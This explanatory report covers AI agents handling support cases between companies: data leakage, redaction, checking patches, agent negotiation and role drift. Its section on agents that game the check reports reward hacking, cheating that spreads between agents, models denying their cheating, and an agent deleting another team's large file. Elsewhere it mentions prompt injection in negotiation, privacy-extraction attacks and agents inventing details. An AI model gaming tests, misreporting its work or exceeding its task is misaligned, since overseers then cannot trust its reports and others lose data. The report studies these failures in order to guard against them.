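Some products already let an agent send diagnostic data. TrueWatch's *Collect and Send an Agent Bug Report from a Session* explains how a user can ask the company's agent to collect a report and email support a link to it. By default, the report includes the user's original messages, recent logs and environment variables (settings that often contain credentials). The agent masks secrets in only one configuration file.

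In standard mode, the user must approve a list of what the agent will collect. In full-access mode, the agent collects and uploads the report without asking. TrueWatch warns that reports can contain keys, tokens and personal information, and advises users to check the recipient's address before sending. The platform keeps each report for 30 days by default, so a secret can stay there after the fault is fixed.

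People are not necessarily much more careful than agents. People uploaded the HAR files to Okta and typed credentials into support cases. An agent could apply the same redaction every time, but it can also send a dozen logs in an afternoon, and each log adds information that someone could combine with the rest.

*Customer support in the age of coding agents* proposes that a person check outgoing messages that may be confidential. This requires first identifying those messages, which the Titan and Borealis examples show a program could easily get wrong.

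### Experiments on what agents disclose

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested how well an agent keeps secrets when another company's agent asks for them. An assistant with access to a person's emails, finances and medical history had to plan a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package. The outside agent asked for details it didn't need and gave a plausible reason. For example, it asked about someone's retirement plans, saying they would help it find a suitable house.

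The benchmark has 611 of these privacy attacks. Across the three settings, they succeeded 84.7% of the time against GPT-5, 72.9% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 37.9% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also completed less of its task, which may partly explain its lower rate.

Information closely related to the task leaked most. When Claude was arranging insurance, 94.1% of attacks succeeded if they sought details of something the insurer needed only in outline, compared with 57.7% if they sought unrelated information. This is a problem for technical support, where almost everything in a log has some connection to the fault and almost any request for more detail sounds reasonable.

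*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a counterpart with opposing interests, such as a landlord negotiating rent. It measured how much exploitable information the counterpart could recover from a reply, weighted by how damaging the information was. The result was 11.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.3% for GPT-5.5. ConVerse used a different measure, so these lower figures don't show how much models have improved.

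Training a small Llama model cut its leakage from 37.0% to 5.6% and made it slightly better at its task. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when the model added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. For example, just before the companies discuss compensation, a customer's agent could mention that Acme has no other supplier.

Agents also leak confidential information when nobody is trying to extract it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks, such as updating a manager about a job candidate. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leakage rate, at 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. These rates overstate leakage in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The agents were also mostly writing to people, not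 to other agents.

On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect but 76.5% of the booking details. Like a keyword filter, they seem more likely to miss confidential information that doesn't look secret.

Running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one leak from 32.5% to 46.0% for Claude Opus 5. If the attempts had been independent, the share would have risen to about 86% (1 − 0.675^5). Leaks therefore tend to recur on the same tasks, so a company that tests its agent on typical support cases could find many of the problem cases in advance.

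Fu and colleagues found that models in simulated office work were generally more careful with outsiders. GPT-5 disclosed 4.2% of the sensitive items when writing to someone outside the company and 13.9% when writing to a superior. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Sharma and colleagues found the same in 4,410 conversations between pairs of agents running on small open models.

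In those conversations, leakage rose by up to three times when the exchange went from one turn to six. Much of it seems to happen early. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), 188 of the 311 first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns. A person who joins only when a case drags on may be too late to prevent many of these disclosures.

### What goes wrong when agents withhold information

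Telling agents to keep secrets has its own drawback. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents with different owners a shared task and told each what it must not reveal. When both agents ran on GPT-5.1, they completed the task in 76% of 100 scenarios and kept their secrets in 73%, but did both in only 56%.

Some agents became so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification. Others invented details in place of the ones they couldn't share, which caused 41% of task failures in the sample that Park and colleagues examined.

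In a bug report, an invented detail is worse than a missing one. If Acme's agent replaces the real version number with an invented one, the vendor's agent may spend hours testing the wrong version. It is much safer to write "version number withheld", so the other side knows something is missing and can ask whether it matters.

### Redaction at the source

The safest time to remove a secret is before the agent reads it. Acme can set its software never to log session tokens, and can run a redaction program on everything else. The redaction program should replace each confidential value with a consistent placeholder, so that "user 7" is the same person on every line. The vendor's agent can still see that all the failures affect one user.

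A placeholder such as "user 7" shows nothing about the value it replaces. If the fault occurs only when a name contains an apostrophe, the placeholder hides the cause. Acme can keep some properties of the original, such as its length or the types of character in it, but each one makes the person slightly easier to identify.

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, built a program that removes unnecessary data from an agent's requests to outside services. In their main example, a user asks about the weather near their cancer hospital, and the agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and address. The program gives each request a privacy cost:

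cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity) over all the sensitive items.

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the service needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street and postcode score 3 each, totalling 10. The program changes the location to "New York, NY", which the service needs, so the total falls to zero.

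Without such a program, three models included unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of requests. When told to protect privacy, they still included it in 36% to 76%. On 307 requests from live models, the program cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%.

That figure covers only the data the program detected, and the program's basic version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. The rewritten requests were all valid in form, but four of the 20 scenarios Li and Xu ran against simulated services failed because the program had removed an address that a map service needed.

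A bug report is harder to redact than a weather request because nobody knows in advance which details are needed to diagnose the fault. In the worked example, the cause was a gap of 33 seconds where the server allowed 30. A program that rounded the gap to "under a minute" would have hidden the cause.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that also makes data coarser instead of deleting it. It might turn a home address into "the Paris area" before the assistant sees it. The filter never reads the other agent's messages, so a persuasive request can't change its rules. In ConVerse's travel setting, it cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 88.5% to 29.3%. Adding a second filter, which turns incoming messages into fixed fields, cut the rate to 7.8% with little effect on the quality of the plans, though fixed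 fields suit travel bookings better than bug reports.

### Synthetic data

Acme can also send a reproduction that contains no real data. If a customer's contract takes eight seconds to process, Acme's agent can generate a meaningless document of the same size and structure and check that it takes just as long.

The fault may depend on something the generator didn't copy, such as an unusual character or a damaged image. Acme can check this before it sends anything by running the script with the synthetic document. If the script still fails in the same way, the vendor can use the script and document to reproduce the fault. If the script no longer fails, the difference between the original and synthetic documents is a clue to the cause. Synthetic data is therefore probably the best first choice whenever a short script can reproduce the fault.

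### Sending the answer instead of the data

When a fault appears only in production, the evidence is in the logs. The vendor's agent can send Acme a query to check and run on its own logs, such as "How many dropped sessions had a gap of more than 30 seconds between signals?" Acme returns the answer, "212 of 214", and keeps the logs.

A query, like a fixed bug report form, misses anything nobody thought to ask about, such as the link with large documents. Acme's agent can partly make up for this by looking for such patterns itself.

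Answers that are harmless on their own can also reveal private information when combined. If one query returns 41 users with failures, and the same query without the Oslo office returns 40, then exactly one person in Oslo was affected. Acme can refuse to report counts for small groups or add random noise to the counts, but both make rare faults harder to find.

A question can also reveal confidential information. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) notes that a query shows which records an agent was looking for. A vendor that asks about one type of security certificate may reveal that it suspects a weakness there. Gurung and colleagues measured this risk using an observer who saw only an agent's web searches. With a small Qwen model, the observer recovered private company information in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model only to do the task better raised this share to 51.8%, while training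 that also penalised leaks lowered it to 6.5% and still improved the model's results.

Acme can disclose even less by attesting to a fact, for example by signing a statement that every dropped session used version 4.2. An independent auditor could inspect the logs and confirm the statement. In principle, Acme could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result. The proof wouldn't show that the hidden log was genuine.

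An attestation is useful for settling a specific point, such as whether Acme had installed the update, but it is a poor way to find an unknown cause because a "yes" gives the vendor's agent nothing else to examine.

### Data-protection duties

If a log contains personal data, the law also limits what a company may send. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Acme would usually be the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor would usually be a processor, which handles the data on Acme's behalf. This brings several duties:

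- Acme may share only the personal data that the investigation needs.
- The two companies need a contract that limits the vendor to Acme's documented instructions and requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends.
- The vendor needs Acme's authorisation before it passes the data to another processor. This can include the company that runs the language model behind the vendor's agent.
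- Both companies must keep the data secure, and the vendor must tell Acme about a breach without undue delay.
- If the data leaves the European Economic Area, the transfer needs a legal safeguard, such as standard contract terms approved by the European Commission.

Acme still has these duties after replacing names with placeholders, as long as it can link "user 7" to a person. If the vendor keeps the logs to train its own support agent, it is probably acting for its own purposes and would then need its own legal basis.

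Guo and colleagues linked the protected information in their tasks to particular laws. By their benchmark's standard, agents broke the GDPR's general rules on lawful use, following instructions and security more often than its special rule on sensitive data such as health records. The personal data in software logs is mostly the ordinary kind that agents protect least well, such as account names and internet addresses.

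## How to tell that a fix works and can be merged

Suppose the vendor's agent in the worked example has written a patch for the session library. It reports that the script that used to fail now runs cleanly, and that it has fixed the bug. The first statement is a test result, and the second goes well beyond it. Four claims are easy to confuse here:

- The agents reproduced the fault. The script fails on version 4.2 with the same error that Acme sees in production.
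- The reproduction now passes. The same script runs without an error on the patched version.
- The patch removes the cause. Acme's sessions will stop dropping, including in conditions that nobody put in the script.
- The change is fit to merge. It does no harm elsewhere, and the people who look after the code are willing to maintain it.

### A patch that hides the error

The agreed script fails every time on version 4.2 because the library's signal reaches the server too late. Suppose the patch makes the library catch the "connection closed" error, open a new session without reporting the error, and carry on. The script now passes every time because it only loads a few pages, which load just as well in a new session. But the server still closes the first session. In production, Acme's program has often logged in to a website and filled in half a form by then, and it loses both the login and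 the form entries. The patch makes things worse for Acme, which no longer gets an error message when a job is left unfinished.

Honest patches can also pass the script and remove only part of the cause:

| Patch | Agreed script | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect silently | Passes | Sessions end as before, and their logins are lost |
| Raise the server's limit from 30 to 35 seconds | Passes | Sessions drop if a pause lasts more than 10 seconds |
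| Send the signal every 10 seconds, as in version 4.1 | Passes | Sessions drop if a pause lasts more than 20 seconds |
| Send the signal from a separate process | Passes | A program that freezes for good keeps its rented browser open |

The last patch removes the cause completely, but the vendor may still refuse it because the signal would no longer show whether the customer's program is working. Acme's slowest documents take 15 seconds, so the 10-second signal is probably good enough. Whether a patch removes the cause therefore depends on which conditions the product has to handle. The two companies should write these down (for example, "pauses of up to 20 seconds") before they argue about the patch.

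The agents can also test their explanation directly. If long gaps between signals caused the fault, a real fix should remove either the gaps or the server's reaction to them. The silent reconnection patch does neither, so the vendor's log would still show sessions closing at 30 seconds as often as before.

### Five checks

The script should fail before the change and pass after it. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of tasks used in the studies of bug reports, applies the same check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has tests that fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. This excludes tests that would have passed anyway. If the fault is intermittent, the script needs enough runs both before and after the change. But the check misses the silent reconnection, and it misses a patch that works only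 for the script, for example by sending extra signals only for the test account.

Next, each company runs the script in its own environment. This rules out invented results and patches that work only because of something on the vendor's machines. Acme has to run the patched library itself, with its own settings and language version. Two passes are still weaker evidence than they look, because both runs use the same script and miss any fault it doesn't test for.

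The existing tests should still pass after the fix. Programmers call these regression tests, and passing them rules out damage to the behaviour they test. The vendor's tests cover the library and Acme's cover the programs that use it, so both companies have to run their own. The vendor's tests aren't enough, since version 4.2 presumably passed them before it reached Acme. Someone should also check that the patch hasn't edited or deleted a test, because the tests could then pass even if the patch broke something.

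The side that didn't write the fix should write new tests and hide them from the agent writing the patch until the patch is finished. Acme's agent might try a 15-second pause, or check that a login survives the pause, which would expose the silent reconnection. This rules out a patch fitted to the one script its author had seen, but it misses any fault Acme didn't think to test for.

Tests can also reject a correct patch. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never names, so valid solutions fail. In another, the tests cover three separate issues, but the description covers only one. Acme's agent could easily make the same mistakes, so it should state each requirement in words and test only that behaviour.

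Last, the merged code must be the code that people reviewed. Version-control systems such as Git give each version an identifier calculated from its contents. Any edit changes the identifier, so an approval tied to that identifier doesn't cover later edits, which need a new review. This check prevents unreviewed changes from being merged, but it can't catch problems the reviewer missed. It also doesn't cover what happens after the merge, when the build may add other packages or someone with stolen publishing credentials can bypass the repository, as happened with Cline. If the vendor has merged other work in the meantime, the tests also have to run again on the combined code.

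### How much passing the tests proves

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

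The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. These flaws mostly made correct fixes fail, so they are evidence that a patch can fail a test and still be correct, but much weaker evidence about whether a patch that passes is correct.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. Scores on this benchmark therefore partly measure memorization, which does not help with a new bug in a private library.

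At the time, OpenAI recommended the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. This audit did find the error that matters most for accepting a fix: tests that cover too little and let incomplete solutions through. This was the problem human reviewers chose most often in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. A reproduction script that two agents wrote in an afternoon is likely to cover even less than the benchmark's tests.

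METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. Some patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem.

The figure of one half already allows for disagreement between reviewers. METR also gave the maintainers human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Fitness to merge is therefore partly a matter of opinion, unlike passing a script. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, so a current agent working with a reviewer would probably do better.

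FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure this gap. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided which unmet requirements would block a merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The grading covers whether the patch is correct, changes only what it needs to, and follows the project's conventions. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail.

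One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch.

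Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the test harder in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The best score in a comparison Anthropic published in November 2026 was 49.1%, for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

A solution scores zero if it misses any blocking requirement, and it can lose marks for style even if it meets them all. The score is therefore not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that meets every blocking requirement must be at least as high as the score, so about half or more for Fable. That is a good result on hard tasks, but far too many patches still fail for a vendor to merge them unread. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has some interest in showing that the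 work remains difficult.

### Agents that game the check

The silent reconnection could be an honest mistake. An agent can also make a test pass on purpose without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

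| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Not all the scenarios involve repairing code. In one, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Acme therefore can't use these figures to predict how many fixes will be false, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to matter. A company can choose a model from the top for its own agent, but it can't choose the other company's model and may not know which one it is.

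Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A better check is to read the patch for any mention of the script's inputs.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

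Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Support work produces wrong tests. For example, if Acme's script misuses the library, a correct patch may never make the script pass, and the vendor's agent has to either report this or cheat.

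Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did when the record had marked it as accepted.

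How far does this apply to agents from different companies? Vaid's agents had the same instructions and shared a record, and they regarded each other as teammates. A vendor's agent has less reason to follow a customer's example. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread, and they carry over differently:

- The "accepted" label works as permission. A customer can't give the vendor's agent permission to break the vendor's rules, so this effect should be weaker between companies. But if the vendor's own automatic check accepts a customer's cheat, the permission comes from the vendor.
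- The record shows a method that works. Code does the same thing whoever wrote it, so this effect could cross the boundary easily. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no author's name, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Saying that it came from an accepted teammate made no difference.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating also spreads through shared code between models from different developers, although some models hardly ever copied it. Their agents still worked in one system towards one goal. Some effect seems likely, but its size is unknown because no agents in either study were told that they represented different companies.

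Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which fits well with having the other company write them. Starting a new session for each support case also seems sensible. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Code review helps too, but Hu and colleagues found that AI reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

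### A customer who approved the result

Gumroad, a platform where creators sell their work, has let a customer decide whether a fix was good enough. The details are second-hand, from *Gumroad's AI Agent Fixed a Bug*, a post by MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents.

Jordie Breuan, who sells through Gumroad, reported three large dashes floating across the sales chart on his phone. Gumroad's support agent reproduced the bug, wrote a test and a patch, and tracked the change until it reached production. It then told Breuan that the fix was live and gave him the standard $25 credit for reporting a bug, all without a person handling the ticket.

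Breuan looked again and said the chart was still wrong. The marker was now in the right place, but the new version had a shaded bar that didn't match the rest of the chart. Sahil, one of Gumroad's founders, decided how it should look, and the agent wrote a second patch. This time the agent couldn't merge until Breuan approved the result, which he did.

The first patch passed the agent's test but did not satisfy the person who had reported the problem. A program can compare screenshots, so MindStudio's claim that no unit test would catch this is a little too strong, but someone still has to decide which screenshot is right. The post's title says that the customer approved the code, but Breuan could judge only the chart. He was well placed to say whether his complaint had been resolved. He could not tell whether the patch would break something for other sellers, so Gumroad still had to check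 that.

Customer approval is also much less informative for a fault like Acme's. Breuan could see the dashes, but Acme can't see that a signal is arriving late. It might well approve the silent reconnection patch because the error messages would have stopped.

### A customer's patch in the vendor's product

Acme's agent may write the fix itself and send it to the vendor. Merging a bad patch harms the vendor and all its other customers, who never saw the patch and may never have had the fault.

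Acme's agent might propose raising the time limit to 35 seconds for everyone, which would slightly increase the bill of every customer whose program crashes. Returning to a signal every 10 seconds would be better for Acme's long documents, but every customer's program would send two and a half times as many signals. An agent that can see only Acme's programs cannot weigh these effects on other customers.

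The vendor therefore needs to run its full set of tests and have the change reviewed by someone who knows why the code is written as it is. It can limit the damage from a faulty change by making the new behaviour an option that Acme switches on, or by releasing it to a small share of customers first. The vendor will also have to maintain the code long after Acme's agent has finished the task.

The vendor can also take Acme's failing script and write its own patch. This is more work for the vendor, but it keeps an outsider's code, which may be careless or malicious, out of the product. It is probably the better choice for a patch longer than a few lines, since the script is the part that the vendor couldn't have produced alone. If the library is open source, Acme can run its own patched copy in the meantime, at its own risk.

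### A vendor's patch in the customer's code

The vendor's agent could instead suggest that Acme process large documents in a separate program. If this patch is bad, Acme and its users suffer most of the damage. The vendor loses only some goodwill and perhaps has to answer another support case, so it has less reason to test the patch thoroughly.

The vendor also can't test thoroughly, because it has seen only the script. Suppose Acme's main program marks a document as finished as soon as the processing function returns. After the patch, the function returns at once and the new program does the work in the background. If the new program crashes, Acme's records will list documents as finished that it never processed. The vendor's script would still pass, because the sessions do stay open.

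Only Acme can find this. It should run the old and new versions on the same set of real documents in a test environment, and compare the results and the number of dropped sessions. It should also make the new program crash on purpose. Acme can undo the change for all its users by itself, whereas a vendor that has released a faulty library has to wait for each customer to install another version.

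A bad patch of this kind normally harms one company, unless the vendor's agent recommends it to everyone with the same symptom. Four hundred customers might then each lose documents and think the problem was theirs alone. The vendor should keep a list of who received each suggested patch so it can warn the others when one customer reports a failure.

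## Agreements between agents and who is bound by them

Finding out why Acme's sessions drop doesn't settle what the two companies owe each other. The vendor lengthened the interval between signals, and Acme's program can't send them for eight seconds at a time. Suppose the vendor's agent writes: "We can release a version with the 10-second interval by Friday and credit Acme $400." Acme's agent replies: "Accepted." On Monday Acme has neither a new version nor a credit. Whether it has grounds for complaint depends on what that exchange was:

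- A proposal sets out terms that a company might agree to. The vendor's agent has made one.
- An agent's "accept" is a message that agrees with a proposal. By itself, it shows only that the two agents no longer disagree.
- An approval is a decision on the terms by someone entitled to make it, such as a manager or an agent with delegated authority over that particular decision.
- A commitment is an obligation that binds a company. It normally arises when both companies have approved the same terms, and it survives if either company replaces its agent the next day.

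Whether "Accepted" is also Acme's approval depends on what Acme has delegated to its agent, as with the earlier message "Acme approves this change". If the vendor's agent had no authority over credits, the vendor may still not have approved anything.

After a fault, a vendor and a customer usually have four things to sort out:

| Question | What the agents can do | What would bind a company |
|---|---|---|
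| Whose code is at fault? | Run tests and agree on an explanation | A company's decision to accept responsibility, whatever the cause |
| Who does the work? | Propose a division | Approval by whoever assigns the engineers |
| By when? | Estimate a date | Approval by whoever controls releases |
| Does the vendor owe a credit? | Calculate it from the contract | The existing contract, or approval of something extra |

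Who was at fault is partly a factual question, so the agents can agree on an answer and both be wrong. With the credit, the risk is that Acme's agent accepts less than the contract already guarantees. Suppose the contract gives Acme a credit of 10% of its monthly bill if more than 1% of sessions fail. Acme pays $9,000 a month and about 5% of its sessions failed, so the vendor already owes it $900. If Acme's agent accepts $400 "in full settlement", it may give up the other $500.

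The agents may interpret the same terms differently. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* points out that agents from different companies have no shared definitions of "offer", "proposal" and "agreement". One agent may use "firm price" for a final figure while the other treats it as an opening bid. The same could happen with a "firm" release date.

### Experiments with bargaining agents

Most experiments on agents with conflicting interests involve prices, not software faults. The best-known experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

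Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller's agent had the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget ranging from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. The agents had 30 rounds to reach a deal.

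Both agents were instructed to refuse any deal outside their limits. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 2.2% and 0.7%. When a weak model sold to a strong one, the seller received about 9.5% less than in a sale between two strong models. Weak buyers paid up to about 2% more.

Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less and tended to take the first price they could afford. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. A vendor that tells its agent "you may credit up to $500" therefore risks making $500 the usual credit. The vendor should also enforce the limit in its billing system.

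In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) compared prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the prompts. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job.

Agents with warm prompts closed more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but the two sides together gained less. These are correlations, since the participants chose their own styles, but they suggest that a vendor that judges its support agent by the number of cases it closes may favour an agent that concedes too much.

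The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make other agents reveal what they would accept, but its counterparts' satisfaction with the negotiation ranked in the bottom 4%. The agent with the best combined results was prompted to prepare in detail before bargaining, and it reached agreement 81% of the time.

This competition couldn't show whether a stronger model captures more value, because every agent ran on the same model, but tianpan.co's blog post on support between agents, *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots*, cites it as evidence that one does. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is better evidence for that claim. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human sign-off, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

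Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. So a customer's satisfaction with a settlement is poor evidence that its agent got good terms.

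Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal, which seems to conflict with the competition's results. But Project Deal was much smaller, and its participants described their preferences in a short interview, whereas the competitors tested and refined their prompts.

Newer benchmarks suggest that the strongest models now make fewer obvious blunders, though these benchmarks use different set-ups and so don't replicate the 2025 studies. In the price negotiations of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 closed 98.2% of the deals that could benefit both sides and none of those that couldn't. It still earned only about 74% as much as the benchmark's ideal reference.

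*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models buy from simulated suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. Opus 4.7 again did best on price, keeping 81% of the bargaining range, while an agent that accepted each supplier's first quote would have kept 50%.

High rates of agreement are less reassuring in a support case than in a sale of goods. A buyer and a seller can usually both gain from a deal, but a support customer is sometimes better off refusing a small credit and relying on its contract.

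### Agents that take the other side's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce, describes a failure in which an agent starts to speak for the other party. In one conversation, a customer's agent that was supposed to book a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and offered a package. The hotel's agent accepted the offer without correcting the mistake.

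The study covered more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Each agent had its own goals and private information. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for signs that an agent had changed roles, and its judgments matched human ones 91.1% of the time in a sample of 150.

This drift appeared in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted in 64% to 73% of cases across the three kinds of deal, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Models that reasoned before answering drifted only slightly less often than those that did not (32.8% against 37.7%). Customers' agents drifted more often than sellers' agents, perhaps because models have seen more examples of assistants that represent a business.

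The drift began at turn 7.6 on average and rarely stopped a deal. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for drift only in those. A company that checks only whether a case has closed would therefore miss the drift. For example, Acme's agent might write after eight turns that "customers should process large documents separately, so a credit would not be appropriate", and the vendor's system would record the ticket as resolved.

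Explicit instructions to represent only the customer didn't prevent role drift, and regular reminders of the role disrupted the conversations. Requiring the agent to state its role in a separate field of every message helped most, cutting drift to 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The models with the highest drift rates, from the Gemini family, couldn't use this format together with their tools, so the remedy hasn't been shown to work for them.

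Drift was less common in simulated medical consultations, where doctor and patient had no money at stake. Finding a software fault is more like a consultation, while arguing over a credit is more like a sale. Handling them in separate conversations would be sensible, so that Acme's agent doesn't start negotiating after ten friendly turns of debugging. Current models may drift less than those in the study, but that needs testing.

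### Why nobody notices a deadlock

Agents can also keep negotiating without reaching an agreement. Zhu, Sun and colleagues called a negotiation deadlocked if it reached the 30-round limit without a deal or a clear refusal. In many such cases, the buyer kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price. By contrast, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses as its benchmark an economic theory which predicts that rational bargainers settle within two rounds if both can gain.

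*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", in which each message is fluent and relevant but is rejected, and the next one repeats the same approach in new words. Support software is likely to miss these loops because it looks for signs that a human customer is stuck: angry language, repeated questions or a request to speak to a person. An agent doesn't get angry or tired, and it usually rephrases a question instead of repeating it.

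tianpan.co gives the example of two agents that exchange messages about an invoice eleven times before the thread dies. Neither company notices until the customer's finance chief asks why the credit never arrived.

Even if one agent recognises the deadlock, it can bring in only its own company's staff. If the vendor's agent calls an engineer, she ends up arguing with Acme's agent. A2A doesn't solve this, because when the vendor's agent marks the task as "input required", Acme's agent can supply the input without anyone at Acme seeing it.

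In *E-Commerce Bench*, models opened 10.9% of their negotiation sessions mid-year and never returned to them. The very high rate of agreement excludes these sessions. A support case can end the same way, with each company's system waiting for the other.

#### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a limit on the number of turns. The site tianpan.co suggests that a company which can't tell whether the other side is an agent should assume it is once a conversation runs longer than 99% of the company's conversations with humans. In the Salesforce experiments, conversations without drift lasted 8.7 turns on average, so a limit as low as seven turns would have prevented some drift but also interrupted many normal conversations.

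Another test is whether the set of possible outcomes is shrinking. Suppose Acme's agent asks for $900 and the vendor's agent offers $400. If they move to $850 and $450, the gap has fallen from $500 to $400. If the agents then spend four messages defending those figures in different words, the software should stop the exchange, even if they haven't repeated a sentence.

This test needs a minimum rate of progress, or an agent could pass it by conceding one dollar at a time. It also needs an exception for new evidence. If Acme discovers that some documents take 15 seconds, the agents may have good reason to reconsider a fix they had rejected.

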